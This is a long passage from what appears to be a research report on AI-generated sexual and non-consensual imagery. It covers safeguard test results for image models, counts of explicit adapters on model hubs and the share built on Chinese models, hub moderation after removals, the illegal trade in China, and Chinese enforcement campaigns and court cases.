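| STG | 89.22% | 3.14 |
| Ethical-Lens | 94.12% | 2.29 |
| SteerDiff | 96.08% | 2.19 |

A safeguard can flag most attempts without preventing much harm. STG flagged 89% of attempts but lowered the average score by only 0.24 points. SteerDiff lowered it by 1.19, which is half of the possible reduction, since the lowest score on the scale is 1. A host that refused every flagged request could do better than these averages suggest, but it would also refuse any harmless requests flagged by mistake.

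The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard would flag them by mistake. A safeguard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. For example, a service might receive a million requests, 1% of them harmful. If its safeguard caught 96% of the harmful requests but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 9,600 requests correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about five in every six flags would be mistakes. The 5% is invented, and a host would need the real figure before deciding whether to block flagged requests automatically or send them to a reviewer.

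The sample is also small. Only one of the six derivatives was advertised for sexual content. With that model, the four safeguards that intervene lowered average harmfulness from 3.88 to between 2.20 and 3.41, depending on the safeguard. Ethical-Lens checks the prompt for unsafe content, so it flagged the same 32 of 34 prompts for every derivative, and its score depends on only 34 separate cases. Allowing only for chance, it might flag anywhere from about 81% to 98% of similar prompts.

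The standard safety checker's poor result also needs careful interpretation, because only ten of the prompts were sexual and a filter aimed at nudity would probably not flag a weapon or a copied cartoon character. The checker still looks too weak to be a host's only safeguard.

A host that accepts other people's adapters needs to check both the prompt and the picture. An adapter can't interfere with a prompt check, because the check happens before the model runs. But an adapter trained to produce explicit pictures might do so in response to an innocent prompt, and only a check of the picture would catch that.

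Wang and colleagues suggest that hosts screen models before offering them and that cloud training services check both the customer's training pictures and the finished model. They also want hubs to share fingerprints of banned files, so that a file removed from one hub doesn't reappear on another. Fingerprints are quick to compare, but an ordinary one matches only exact copies of a file. None of these measures affects someone who already has the files and makes pictures at home.

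In China, a hub that lets visitors generate images on its website already has a provider's duty to stop illegal content. An assessor should therefore test the hub's filter with third-party adapters switched on, using both harmful and harmless prompts, because a good result for the base model alone is weak evidence of what visitors can make.

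## Counting explicit adapters and the share built on Chinese models

Tests of altered models show what a file can do, but not how many such files exist, how often people download them or whose base models they use. Researchers estimate these things from public listings on model hubs, where uploaders name and tag each file and describe its purpose. This method avoids generating abusive pictures, and other researchers can repeat it. But it depends on what uploaders choose to write and misses files that people keep to themselves or trade in private groups.

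Chinese models account for a much larger share in counts of explicit video than in counts of still-image models. In the broadest count of harmful image models, about 4% used a base model from Alibaba or Tencent. In most counts of explicit video, the two companies' models account for more than 70%.

### Models that imitate real people

Two research teams studied the same American hub, the largest for hobbyist image models, at about the same time. Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, searched the hub's listings more broadly and collected 231,252 models and 40.6 million images. Of the adapters, 33,804 (15%) were flagged as imitating a real person.

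The two totals differ by 2%, which suggests that both are about right for that hub. They largely cover the same files, so adding them together would double-count.

Neither total is a count of pornographic models. The hub banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had reason not to advertise that use. Fewer than 1% of the celebrity models had an openly explicit tag, although 14.5% had one that hinted at sex appeal. Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on two hubs and found 2,083 that imitated real people. The names of 257 of these, about 12%, signalled sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. The researchers generated no images, so they couldn't tell how people used the others.

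The totals don't count victims either. Wagner and Cetinic asked three language models who each adapter depicted, discarded the cases where the answers conflicted, and merged adapters of the same person. They identified 8,243 people from 33,804 adapters. The true number may be higher, since a language model can recognise only people with some public record. Download counts are also a poor guide to harm, because someone who downloads a file may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it.

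The finding that 96% of the targets were women comes from the 2,083 models that Hawkins and colleagues classified by hand. They selected models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and a minimum number of downloads (250 on the largest hub). This leaves out rarely downloaded models of private individuals and nearly everything built on another base model, so the study can't show what share was built on Chinese models. Its data also end in December 2024, before Alibaba published Wan2.1, Qwen-Image or Z-Image.

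The Flux figures are still relevant to China because they show how quickly hobbyists adopt a better base model. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the Flux adapters in the study's sample from the largest hub imitated real people.

Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of the hub's images rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They appear to count every image above the hub's lowest rating, and the next rating up covers revealing clothes and mild gore. Much of the 80% may therefore be closer to what Chinese regulators call vulgar than to what a Chinese court would call obscene. Wagner and Cetinic also note that the software used for such ratings wrongly flags images of women more often than images of men.

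### What people ask for

Requests give a better idea of what people want than listings, which show what is supplied. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied requests on the same American hub, where users could offer a small payment for a model, image or video. They collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for adapters, which buyers can reuse. Explicit requests paid $6.00 on average and other requests $5.30.

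Explicit requests made up 48% of the total and, by September 2024, more than half of weekly requests. A request counted as explicit if it had even one explicit example picture, so the figure measures what requesters would accept, which may be broader than what they mainly wanted.

Only 323 requests were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and 24 of the 323 were explicit. The last count is probably too low. The language model that sorted the requests refused to process very explicit pictures, so Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the title and description of requests that the hub had already rated explicit. It would have missed any of these that identified someone only by a photograph. The hub also banned requests for real people in August 2024, which gave requesters a reason to disguise such requests.

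Cui and colleagues studied an anonymous forum that did not restrict whom users could target. Requests there for sexual images of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one. Non-celebrities also appeared in 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual images and videos the researchers identified on the forum. This majority is less certain than the gap in requests because the classifier that separated celebrities from other people was correct for 88% of a test sample and may have mislabeled some lesser-known celebrities as non-celebrities.

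The hub studies probably miss most of this abuse. Strangers download adapters that imitate film stars, but hardly anyone except the maker wants one that imitates a classmate. An abuser who uses a model that turns a photograph into a video may not need an adapter of the victim. Counts of listings are therefore better evidence of the supply of tools than of who is harmed.

### A census of eight hubs

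The broadest count is by Wang and colleagues, who found 23,947 harmful models on eight hubs up to 31 May 2026. They classed a purpose as harmful if at least one of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it, so the total includes models that imitate copyrighted characters (38%). About 18,100 models (75.74%) have a sexual purpose. These shares overlap because one model can have several purposes.

The researchers searched each hub for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own policies, which produced 42,906 candidates. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read each listing and kept the 28,948 that appeared to make pictures from text. It then sorted these into 17 harmful purposes and a harmless group. It put about 83% in a harmful group, but this figure is weak evidence about hubs as a whole because the search had looked for harmful words.

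Two experts checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. In the first stage, GPT-5 never wrongly included a model but missed about 10% of those it should have kept. In the second, 88.2% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned 93.7% of the labels it should have. For example, it wrongly classified one model as promoting political misinformation when the model's description warned against political manipulation.

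These rates apply to labels, and a model can have several, but they allow a rough correction:

23,947 × 0.882 ≈ 21,100 models correctly counted as harmful

21,100 ÷ 0.937 ≈ 22,500 after adding the harmful models GPT-5 missed

Allowing for the models lost in the first stage as well brings the estimate to about 25,000. The classifier's mistakes therefore roughly cancel out.

The keyword search adds more uncertainty, because nobody knows how many uploaders avoid the words on the list. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words with symbols or numbers, and they regard their total as a lower bound.

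That is reasonable for listings but doubtful for distinct models. The researchers counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately. According to their labels, 9,760 of the listings (41%) were mirrors, which one hub had copied from another. Removing all of them would leave 14,187. That is too few, because some of the originals no longer exist or were on hubs outside the study, but it shows how much copying can inflate the total.

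Detailed training records would make such counts more reliable, but Africa and colleagues found them for fewer than a quarter of the adapters on a large hub. Whether an adapter had them depended largely on the software its maker had used. For most adapters, a researcher has to trust the uploader's description or examine the file itself.

The label is also weak evidence of how people use a model. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that together used 216 of the models. They identified only 15 as designed for harmful services, but they couldn't classify 240 because the descriptions were missing or incomplete.

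### The Chinese share of image models

Of the 23,947 models, 22,135 named their base model. Z-Image accounts for 830 of these, Qwen-Image for 148, and two Hunyuan image models for one each:

(830 + 148 + 1 + 1) ÷ 22,135 = 980 ÷ 22,135 ≈ 4.4%

The share depends partly on which models count as Chinese. HiDream also has a Chinese developer. Wang and colleagues do not give national origins for PixArt or NoobAI, and NoobAI is derived from SDXL, so the table includes these two only to show how high the share could be if they were counted.

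| Models counted as Chinese | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan | 980 of 22,135 | 4.4% |
| The same, plus HiDream | 984 of 22,135 | 4.4% |
| The same, plus PixArt and NoobAI | 1,196 of 22,135 | 5.4% |
| The same, plus every model with an unknown base | 3,008 of 23,947 | 12.6% |

Even on the most extreme assumption, only about one in eight explicit adapters is built on a Chinese model. SDXL and the hobbyist families derived from it account for 64% of the models with a known base, and Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 account for another 22%. The great majority of these files would still exist if Chinese companies had never published an image model.

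The 4.4% covers all harmful purposes, because Wang and colleagues do not break down the base models by purpose. The share among the 18,100 sexual models could be lower, or it could be as high as about 5.4% if all 980 models built on Chinese base models were sexual.

A total built up over several years favours older base models. The earliest harmful model in the collection dates from October 2022, but Alibaba published Z-Image in 2025, so people had at most 17 months to build on it before the count ended. They added at least 49 new models a month. FLUX.1, a Western model released in August 2024, gained 1,844 in about 22 months, or 84 a month. Z-Image's monthly rate may have been close to that or even higher, depending on when in 2025 it came out.

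The Chinese share is much higher among models built on newer generators that use flow matching. Of the 2,993 harmful models in this group, 979 were built on Z-Image, Qwen-Image or HunyuanImage:

979 ÷ 2,993 ≈ 33%

This is a better guide to what hobbyists choose among recent models, although the group also includes FLUX.1 models from 2024. The current total can't show whether hobbyists are moving to Chinese models or just trying them alongside SDXL. To find out whether the Chinese share is rising, researchers would need to publish monthly counts of new explicit adapters for each base model, with copies removed.

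### Video models since Wan2.1

Wang and colleagues excluded text-to-video models, so Wan does not appear in their census. The exclusion matters because Chinese models are much more important in video.

A day after Alibaba released Wan2.1 in February 2025, 404 Media found versions on the American hub that users had altered to make pornography, each with hundreds of downloads. A user in a Telegram channel for non-consensual material compared Wan favourably with Tencent's Hunyuan model, which the group had used since its release about two months earlier. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the reporter.

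The episode shows how little time a developer has to react after publishing weights. But a few hundred downloads is not many, and early adopters may lose interest in a new model. The Telegram discussion also suggests that Wan partly replaced another Chinese model, in which case some of the abuse would have happened without it.

Later evidence shows that the interest lasted. Kamachee and colleagues selected ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then counted search results for each family in six Reddit groups, on the American hub and on an archive of the hub's models. The table shows the share of these results for Wan and for Tencent's HunyuanVideo.

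| What they counted | Wan, explicit | Wan, other | HunyuanVideo, explicit | HunyuanVideo, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results in Reddit groups | 40.1% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Models on the hub and archive | 62.0% | 41.2% | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Videos on the hub | 94.1% | 90.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |

Together, the two Chinese families account for 78% of the explicit models and 99% of the explicit videos on these sites. The 99% covers only four families, because the researchers had no video figures for the other six. On Reddit, the two account for 46%, about the same as Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion. The Reddit results also include complaints, questions and passing mentions of a model.

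Wan's share of ordinary videos on the hub is almost as high as its share of explicit ones, so people there seem to prefer it for nearly everything. The model listings are better evidence that Wan is linked to pornography in particular, because its share of explicit models is one and a half times its share of other models. Kamachee and colleagues also describe HunyuanVideo as disproportionately used for explicit content, but that holds for only one of their three measures. On Reddit and among the model listings, HunyuanVideo's share of explicit material is lower than its share of other material.

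Cui and colleagues avoided the problem of search results by examining videos people had posted. They ran five frames from each video through a commercial detector and assigned the video to the model the detector named most often. Hunyuan came second to Wan with 7.3%, bringing the combined Chinese share to 73.8%. Wan accounted for 70.7% of the videos of non-celebrities and 61.0% of the videos of celebrities.

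The evidence Cui and colleagues cite for the detector's accuracy is about telling AI pictures from real ones, not identifying which model made them. They also do not separate the versions of Wan, so the 66.5% they attribute to it may include videos from Alibaba's hosted versions. Even so, Wan's lead over Hunyuan is so large that moderate errors would not change the order.

The forum's still images show a very different pattern. Stable Diffusion and SDXL produced 42.4% of the fully generated ones, and Flux produced another 15.3%. All other models produced the remaining 42.3%, so Chinese models account for at most that share.

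Anyone who only counted adapters would have missed the importance of Wan, which was the base model for only 1.7% of the adapters on the large hub that Africa and colleagues studied. A few good adapters can serve thousands of users, and a user who starts from a photograph doesn't need a separate adapter for each victim. To learn which models people use for abuse, assessors should therefore give more weight to samples of finished videos than to the number of adapters.

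These figures don't prove that Wan is easier to misuse than its rivals. It may simply have been the best free video model available. To test this, researchers would have to give the same explicit requests to several unaltered video models, then measure how much training each one needs before it produces the requested content.

### Hub rules and what the hubs contain

Wang and colleagues divided sexual purposes into five categories, ranging from sexual content involving minors to sexualised poses, and recorded which of them each hub's policy prohibits or restricts. The table compares these policies with the number of harmful models of all kinds that they found on six hubs.

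| Hub | Sexual purposes covered by its policy | Harmful models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| LiblibAI | All five | 1,708 |
| ModelScope | All five | 20 |
| SeaArt | All five | 806 |
| Hugging Face | One | 621 |
| Shakker | None | 1,015 |
| TensorArt | None | 781 |

LiblibAI, a Chinese hub, has one of the strictest policies of the six and the largest number of harmful models. Its policy covers 16 of the 17 harmful purposes, all except misleading health information, for which Wang and colleagues found only four models across all eight hubs. At least 1,704 of LiblibAI's 1,708 models therefore had a label that its own rules prohibit or restrict. Perhaps 200 of the 1,708 are classifier errors, which would leave about 1,500.

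LiblibAI marked 387 of the models as mirrored from elsewhere. It had an opportunity to check each of these listings before publishing its own copy.

Chinese hubs must remove problematic models, so these listings raise a question about enforcement. They do not show how long each model had been online or whether it could produce an image a court would call obscene. Wang and colleagues do not break down each hub's total by purpose, so many of the models may only imitate copyrighted characters. Downloads were modest, averaging 117 per model, compared with 1,549 on the largest American hub.

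ModelScope's total of 20 could mean that Alibaba moderates its hub well, but there are other possible explanations. Hobbyists may prefer hubs devoted to images, while ModelScope hosts all kinds of AI models. Its search engine may also block sensitive words, in which case a keyword search would find few models whatever the hub contained. Wang and colleagues' example keywords are all in English, and if the rest are too, the search would miss models described only in Chinese. A researcher could check by reading the descriptions of a random sample of ModelScope's image adapters.

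Some uploaders expect Chinese moderation to be strict. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had filled the descriptions of 12 models with 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases to deter theft. A strictly moderated platform might automatically remove any copy that included the phrases.

Wang and colleagues do not state who owns SeaArt, Shakker or TensorArt, so the totals for these sites shouldn't count as evidence about Chinese-run hubs until their ownership is confirmed. LiblibAI and Shakker clearly share some users. Forty models on the two sites advertise the same service for mass-producing social media accounts, with the same contact details, and 42 of the harmful models on Shakker link to copies on LiblibAI. If the two sites also share an owner, the difference between their policies would suggest that the company writes stricter rules for China than for other markets.

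A hub's written policy is a poor guide to how it moderates. SeaArt's policy covers all five sexual purposes, but 749 of its 806 harmful models were copies from the largest American hub, and Wang and colleagues describe SeaArt as archiving models that other hubs have removed. TensorArt's policy covers none of the five, but Kamachee and colleagues left the site out of one of their searches because it actively moderated such content. TensorArt may rely on a general ban on illegal material, or its moderators may go further than its published rules.

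### What happened when a hub tightened its rules

On 23 April 2025 the largest American hub tightened its content rules. The next day, thousands of its models seem to have appeared on an archive site that has no content policy. Wang and colleagues' collection has more new listings from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive accounted for 62% of that month's listings, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April.

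Much of what the researchers call a migration may have been copying. The archive exists to preserve models from other hubs, so its operators could have saved thousands of listings at once without the original uploaders deciding to move them. The new rules also had little immediate effect on supply. The American hub gained 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

In May 2025 the hub banned all models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic report that about 5,000 of these models then reappeared on Hugging Face, even though its policy forbids sexual material made without consent. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some of the models remained available there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

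Users of the anonymous forum knew where to find deleted models. Cui and colleagues collected links to 1,451 explicit models from the forum and from guides shared there, and 98.7% of the models came through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once. A deletion may still stop less committed users who look only on the main hub, but nobody has measured how many people give up at that point.

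The copies are also harder to find by keyword. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 collections on an ordinary model hub, and 80% of these collections had an empty description or none at all. Moderators and researchers who search for suspicious words would miss them. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, so a host could remove many of them by acting against those accounts, without interpreting any descriptions.

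## The illegal trade inside China and what the enforcement figures show

People in China can buy explicit AI material without downloading a model and learning to run it. Sellers offer finished videos, pictures made to order and ready-made undressing tools, often through private chat groups and foreign messaging apps. The CAC ran national campaigns against the misuse of AI in 2025 and 2026 and published large totals of what it had removed. These totals show that regulators are active, but they are poor evidence of whether the trade is shrinking.

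### What sellers offer and charge

In September 2026 the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 investigated apps that show sexually explicit short dramas made with AI. The newspaper's article *AI色情短剧黑链曝光* (2026) reports that anyone, including children, could watch them for 50 yuan (about $7) a month. Some of the dramas involved minors, violence or other crimes.

A reporter posing as a buyer contacted several sellers and obtained a price list. For 10 yuan, a buyer got a web page full of advertisements for gambling and pornography; for 20 yuan, a link to an app that was awkward to download; and for 30 yuan, a link that worked immediately. The sellers traded in private groups that usually had no more than 20 members and closed after about a week, and new ones kept forming.

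At these prices, a full group would bring in at most 600 yuan, so a seller loses very little when one is closed. A seller would need 17 full groups paying the top rate to reach 10,000 yuan, the income at which selling obscene material becomes a crime, but could reach the criminal threshold for the number of videos much sooner.

The people who make the dramas appear to work on a larger scale. The newspaper describes a supply chain of resellers, app operators, tool developers and recruiters, and its headline mentions a scriptwriting job paying 40,000 yuan a month. An operator would need 800 subscribers at 50 yuan to cover that salary. The advertised salary suggests that the operators expected many more customers than one chat group could supply, though it doesn't prove that anyone was paid that amount.

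Sellers also offer undressing tools in Chinese on Telegram, a messaging app that China blocks. In mid-2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found an account demonstrating one. The seller said the tool worked on pictures of celebrities and colleagues and could also swap faces. The best evidence of the scale of the trade in made-to-order images comes from criminal cases such as the one in Yuyao.

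Regulators can't simply ban every tool that could fake a real person. Colville describes a small Chinese app that its developer markets to busy livestream sellers. One user showed that the app could imitate a passer-by's face and voice from less than two minutes of material.

### The 2025 campaign

The CAC announced a three-month campaign on 30 April 2025. *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”* (2025) translates the notice, which lists 13 targets in two phases. The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them. The first of its six targets covered undressing tools, models that companies had failed to file, and the cloning of faces and voices without consent. The other five included tutorials for illegal tools, poor control of training data and missing labels.

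The second phase dealt with content. Only one of its seven targets was pornographic and vulgar material, and that target also covered bloody scenes and frightening monsters. The others included rumours, impersonation, fake social media accounts and harm to minors.

In the first phase, up to 20 June, the authorities dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal content and acted against over 3,700 accounts (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*). The products included apps, AI agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat (Digital Policy Alert, *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*).

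Shanghai published its own figures that June. TechNode reported that platforms there had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents and penalised more than 1,400 accounts. Three AI services also faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements.

### The 2026 campaign

A separate action in February 2026 concerned unlabelled AI content. TechNode (2026) lists the violations as invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents, so the totals probably have little to do with pornography.

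On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign with 14 targets. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) mentions disinformation, minors' rights and distorted versions of literary classics, but not pornography. GMT8 Press' longer English version, *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, shows that several targets in the second phase covered sexual content. Intimate pictures of public figures counted as impersonation, sexually provocative pictures of women as violent and vulgar content, and undressing tools and adult chatbots as illegal services.

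The table sets out the results in order. All figures are minimums or approximations, apart from the number of accounts in February 2026.

| Action | Products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign, first phase, to 20 June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| Shanghai, late April to June 2025 | 2,700 AI agents | 820,000 | 1,400 |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | Not reported | 543,000 | 13,421 |
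| National campaign, first phase, to 6 July 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| National campaign, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

In the first phase of 2026, the authorities also took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets, according to the CAC's statement of 6 July 2026.

The CAC describes the 5.61 million items as a cumulative total, but they must be from the second phase alone, because the first phase had already passed 6 million. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) doesn't mention the phases, so an English reader could mistake 5.61 million for the whole campaign's total. The two phases together come to about 11.6 million items, assuming nobody counted an item twice.

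The CAC's statement of 2 September 2026 describes seven kinds of case. Only one explicitly involves obscene material. In that one, several services hosted AI agents whose cover pictures, descriptions and conversations contained obscene content. Services that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Another kind involved AI pictures of public figures kissing, hugging or dancing suggestively, which would normally be considered vulgar rather than obscene. The remaining cases include altered classics, rumours and automated social media accounts.

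### What companies changed

The CAC's statements describe changes that companies made during the campaigns but don't quote the regulators' instructions, so it is unclear which changes were compulsory and which the companies had already planned.

| Companies | Change | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Rejected or removed content that broke the rules | 2025 |
| Weibo | Removed tutorials and advertisements for illegal AI products | 2025 |
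| Douyin | Simulated attacks on its own systems | 2025 |
| Alibaba, Kuaishou, MiniMax | Worked on labels in file metadata | 2025 |
| Huawei | Checked filings and labels before listing AI apps | 2026 |
| Alibaba | Improved keyword blocking and matching against known illegal files | 2026 |
| Z.AI | Built a system to review several types of content | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Added checks for suspicious training data | 2026 |
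| Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo, Tencent and others | Expanded databases of faces, voices and known violations | 2026 |
| Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot | Tightened control of training data and outputs | 2026 |
| Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo | Vetted developers more strictly and rechecked apps already on sale | 2026 |

Some of these changes could meaningfully limit sexual images. A phone maker that rechecks its app store can catch an app that added an undressing function after approval. Matching known files stops people from uploading the same picture again, but is much less useful against a generator that makes a new picture every time.

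Face databases probably protect famous people better than anyone else. A platform can recognise an actress in a fake video if it has her face on record, but it is unlikely to have the face of a seller's colleague or classmate. This is a serious limitation, since many victims of non-consensual intimate imagery are not public figures.

Other changes have little to do with pornography. MiniMax, for example, reported blocking attempts to write computer viruses and phishing software in 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that Jiangsu province blocked risky domains connected with AI in 2025. These may have included websites selling undressing tools, but they could just as well have been used for fraud or unfiled chatbots.

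### Microdramas and the broadcasting regulator

China's broadcasting regulator has separate powers over microdramas, video series with episodes of only a few minutes. AI has made them much cheaper to produce. *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) reports that companies and individuals released 430,000 of them in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the previous year's number, and that more than 90% were AI-generated.

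On 1 December 2026 the regulator announced the year's results. Platforms had taken down 195,000 harmful or vulgar microdramas, 280,000 formulaic ones and 42,000 that used somebody's face or voice without permission, according to 新京报's *广电总局部署微短剧专项治理 切实解决低俗化等问题* (2026). They had also deleted over 44 million objectionable viewer comments.

These totals cover the whole year, although many readers will have seen them in news of a crackdown in December. They also include microdramas made without AI. "Harmful or vulgar" covers violence and the worship of wealth as well as sexual content, so the 195,000 isn't a count of pornographic dramas. The much larger group of formulaic dramas includes stories about domineering chief executives and time travel.

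The December total is nearly three times the one announced a month earlier, but the two are in different units. Xinhua's *国家广播电视总局部署开展新一轮微短剧专项治理工作* (2026) reports that the regulator said on 6 November that platforms had removed 75,000 microdramas so far that year. That figure counts titles (部), whereas the December figures count instances (部次), so a drama removed from three platforms could count three times. Counting instances may also explain how the regulator could report 475,000 removals of vulgar and formulaic dramas in a year when producers had released 430,000 dramas by August.

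In its November announcement, the regulator said it started a new two-month round partly because AI was helping vulgar content to rebound after earlier enforcement. This suggests the earlier removals had not lasted, although the regulator gave no figure for the rebound.

In December the regulator ordered platforms to have people review every microdrama before showing it and to make individual uploaders use a dedicated channel. Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent whom Landymore quotes, says the regulator is now also targeting features that keep people watching. Platforms must stop paying viewers to watch and remind them more often to take breaks. These rules could reduce suggestive material on large platforms but are unlikely to affect a hidden app that sells explicit dramas for 50 yuan a month.

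### Reading the enforcement totals

A removal total depends on how much illegal material exists, how hard people look for it and what they count. The 2025 figures show how much the choice of what to count matters. If Shanghai's 820,000 posts were part of the national total of 960,000, the city accounted for 85% of all removals. But Zhejiang reported that its platforms had intercepted or cleared more than 25.5 million items and queries, about 27 times the national total.

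Zhejiang's figure can't be part of the national total of 960,000. Zhejiang's count includes queries, so a user who tried the same forbidden request 50 times might add 50 to it without producing a picture. Even specialists can confuse such figures. The China Media Project wrote that the 2025 campaign had cleaned up "millions of items", which fits Zhejiang's figure but not the national one.

A "product" can also be anything from an app with a million users to a chatbot that somebody set up in ten minutes. Shanghai's 2,700 AI agents equal 77% of the products the CAC reported nationwide, so much of the national total may have been agents. Closing one popular undressing app could do more good than deleting hundreds of agents that nobody used.

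The national totals give no separate figure for sexual content. A regulator could fix this by publishing separate counts of obscene items, vulgar items and complaints from people shown in fake sexual images. This should not require much extra work, because platforms must already sort violations in some way to decide which rule applies.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The first phases of the two campaigns look similar enough to compare. The CAC reported results 51 days after announcing the 2025 campaign and 67 days after announcing the 2026 one, so the table also adjusts for the difference in time.

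| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Increase | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | 3,500 | 14,000 | 4.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Items removed | 960,000 | 6 million | 6.3 times | 4.8 times |
| Accounts | 3,700 | 26,000 | 7.0 times | 5.3 times |

The increase is too large to result from the longer reporting period alone, but it doesn't show that misuse grew. Suppose there were 10 million illegal items in 2025 and platforms found 9.6% of them, which gives the reported 960,000. In 2026, either of these situations would produce 6 million removals:

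- 60 million illegal items × 10% found = 6 million
- 8 million illegal items × 75% found = 6 million

In the first situation, misuse has grown sixfold and enforcement has barely improved. In the second, misuse has fallen by a fifth and platforms have become much better at finding it. The inputs are invented, but the published figures are consistent with both.

There is reason to think both factors rose. AI tools became cheaper and better between the two campaigns, so people probably made more of everything, including illegal material. The CAC also opened a special section for public complaints about AI in 2026. Beijing's reporting channel had handled only 26 reports by June 2025, so complaints had plenty of room to increase.

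The targets also changed. Undressing tools were on the list for the first phase in 2025 but for the second phase in 2026. Between those two phases, the total fell by 31%, from 3,500 products to 2,400 sites and apps. Between the first phases of each year, it rose fourfold. Neither comparison measures enforcement against undressing tools, because the totals include many other products.

The share of sexual content is unknown for both years and could also have changed. If it was 20% of the items in 2025 and 3% in 2026, for example, the number of sexual items would have fallen slightly, from 192,000 to 180,000, while the total rose sixfold.

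Researchers could better measure whether enforcement is working by repeating the same search every three months. They would give testers a fixed amount of time to look for undressing tools on the same platforms, then record how many found one, how long it took and what the sellers charged. If the tools became harder to find and more expensive, enforcement would probably be working. The testers wouldn't need to buy anything or generate a picture.

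### Whether the tools became harder to reach

The CAC said in September 2026 that the second phase had effectively curbed disorder in AI-generated content. Colville was less positive after the first results in 2025, calling China's policies "far from airtight". A quick look through Telegram showed that Chinese-language undressing and face-swapping software was still very easy to find.

Both accounts could be partly right because they concern different platforms. The CAC can order Tencent to remove an undressing app from WeChat, and Colville reports that Tencent did remove such apps. The CAC has no similar power over Telegram. Moving sellers from WeChat to a blocked foreign app still helps somewhat, because teenagers are less likely to come across the tool by accident and buyers need extra software to reach it. It does much less to protect victims from someone determined to make a fake.

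Colville's check is good evidence that the tools were available, but it was informal and didn't count sellers or buyers. It also took place during the three-month campaign, before the phase aimed at pornographic content had finished, so it wasn't a fair test of the full campaign.

The 都市快报 investigation came later, on 1 September 2026, one day before the CAC announced the second-phase results. It concerned explicit dramas instead of undressing tools. The sellers were partly visible on mainstream Chinese social platforms, where they used vague posts and comments to lead buyers into private groups. So even after four months of a campaign that put pressure on these platforms, the trade had not moved entirely to foreign apps.

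The CAC's list of targets also suggests that "one-click undressing" tools remained common, though it is only modest evidence. The CAC named them in April 2025 and again in April 2026, so officials evidently still considered them a problem after the first campaign. But officials may also have kept the phrase because it is a clear example of an illegal tool.

### Action against open models and adapters

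The 2026 campaign's targets included open-source models, but the GMT8 Press version of the notice applies this to model hubs that neglect their duties as platforms. It does not tell developers to limit the images their published weights can generate.

The July statement says that authorities removed nine open-source datasets, and MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) also gives that number. The statement doesn't identify the datasets or explain what was wrong with them, so they may have had no connection with sexual images. It mentions no open-weight models or adapters. The September statement doesn't mention open-source models or hubs.

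Some adapters could be counted in the other categories. The 14,000 AI products include websites, apps, agents and unspecified others, and the 1,300 goods removed from sale might include adapters. A hub may also have deleted files after a private warning from its local regulator. But the published totals are not enough to credit the campaign with such deletions.

Wang and colleagues finished collecting adapter listings from LiblibAI and ModelScope on 31 May 2026, about a month into the campaign. An outside researcher could repeat the same search now to see how many of those adapters have disappeared and how many new ones have replaced them.

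## How Chinese courts decide who produced the obscene material

A court must decide who produced obscene material before it can convict anyone of producing it, whereas a regulator can have an illegal picture removed without working out who made it. AI makes the court's decision difficult because the user types the request, the model generates the picture, and the people who run the service may never see it.

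Who counts as the producer matters because Article 363 of the Criminal Law does not cover customers who keep their pictures, since they make no profit. If courts treated customers as the only producers, a business could sell hundreds of thousands of obscene pictures and nobody would be guilty of producing them, although prosecutors could still charge the operators with selling or spreading them. Courts have instead looked for the person with real control over the output.

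### The control test in the Yuyao case

The Yuyao court stated the test most clearly. 法治日报 reports that the main defendant, Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese game company. In July 2024 he came across a foreign sexual chatbot and decided to build his own. He formed a team of six with a colleague and people he had met online, and they opened their service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Customers paid to chat with a character of their choice, then spent points on pictures. Police opened an investigation that July and had caught all six by September.

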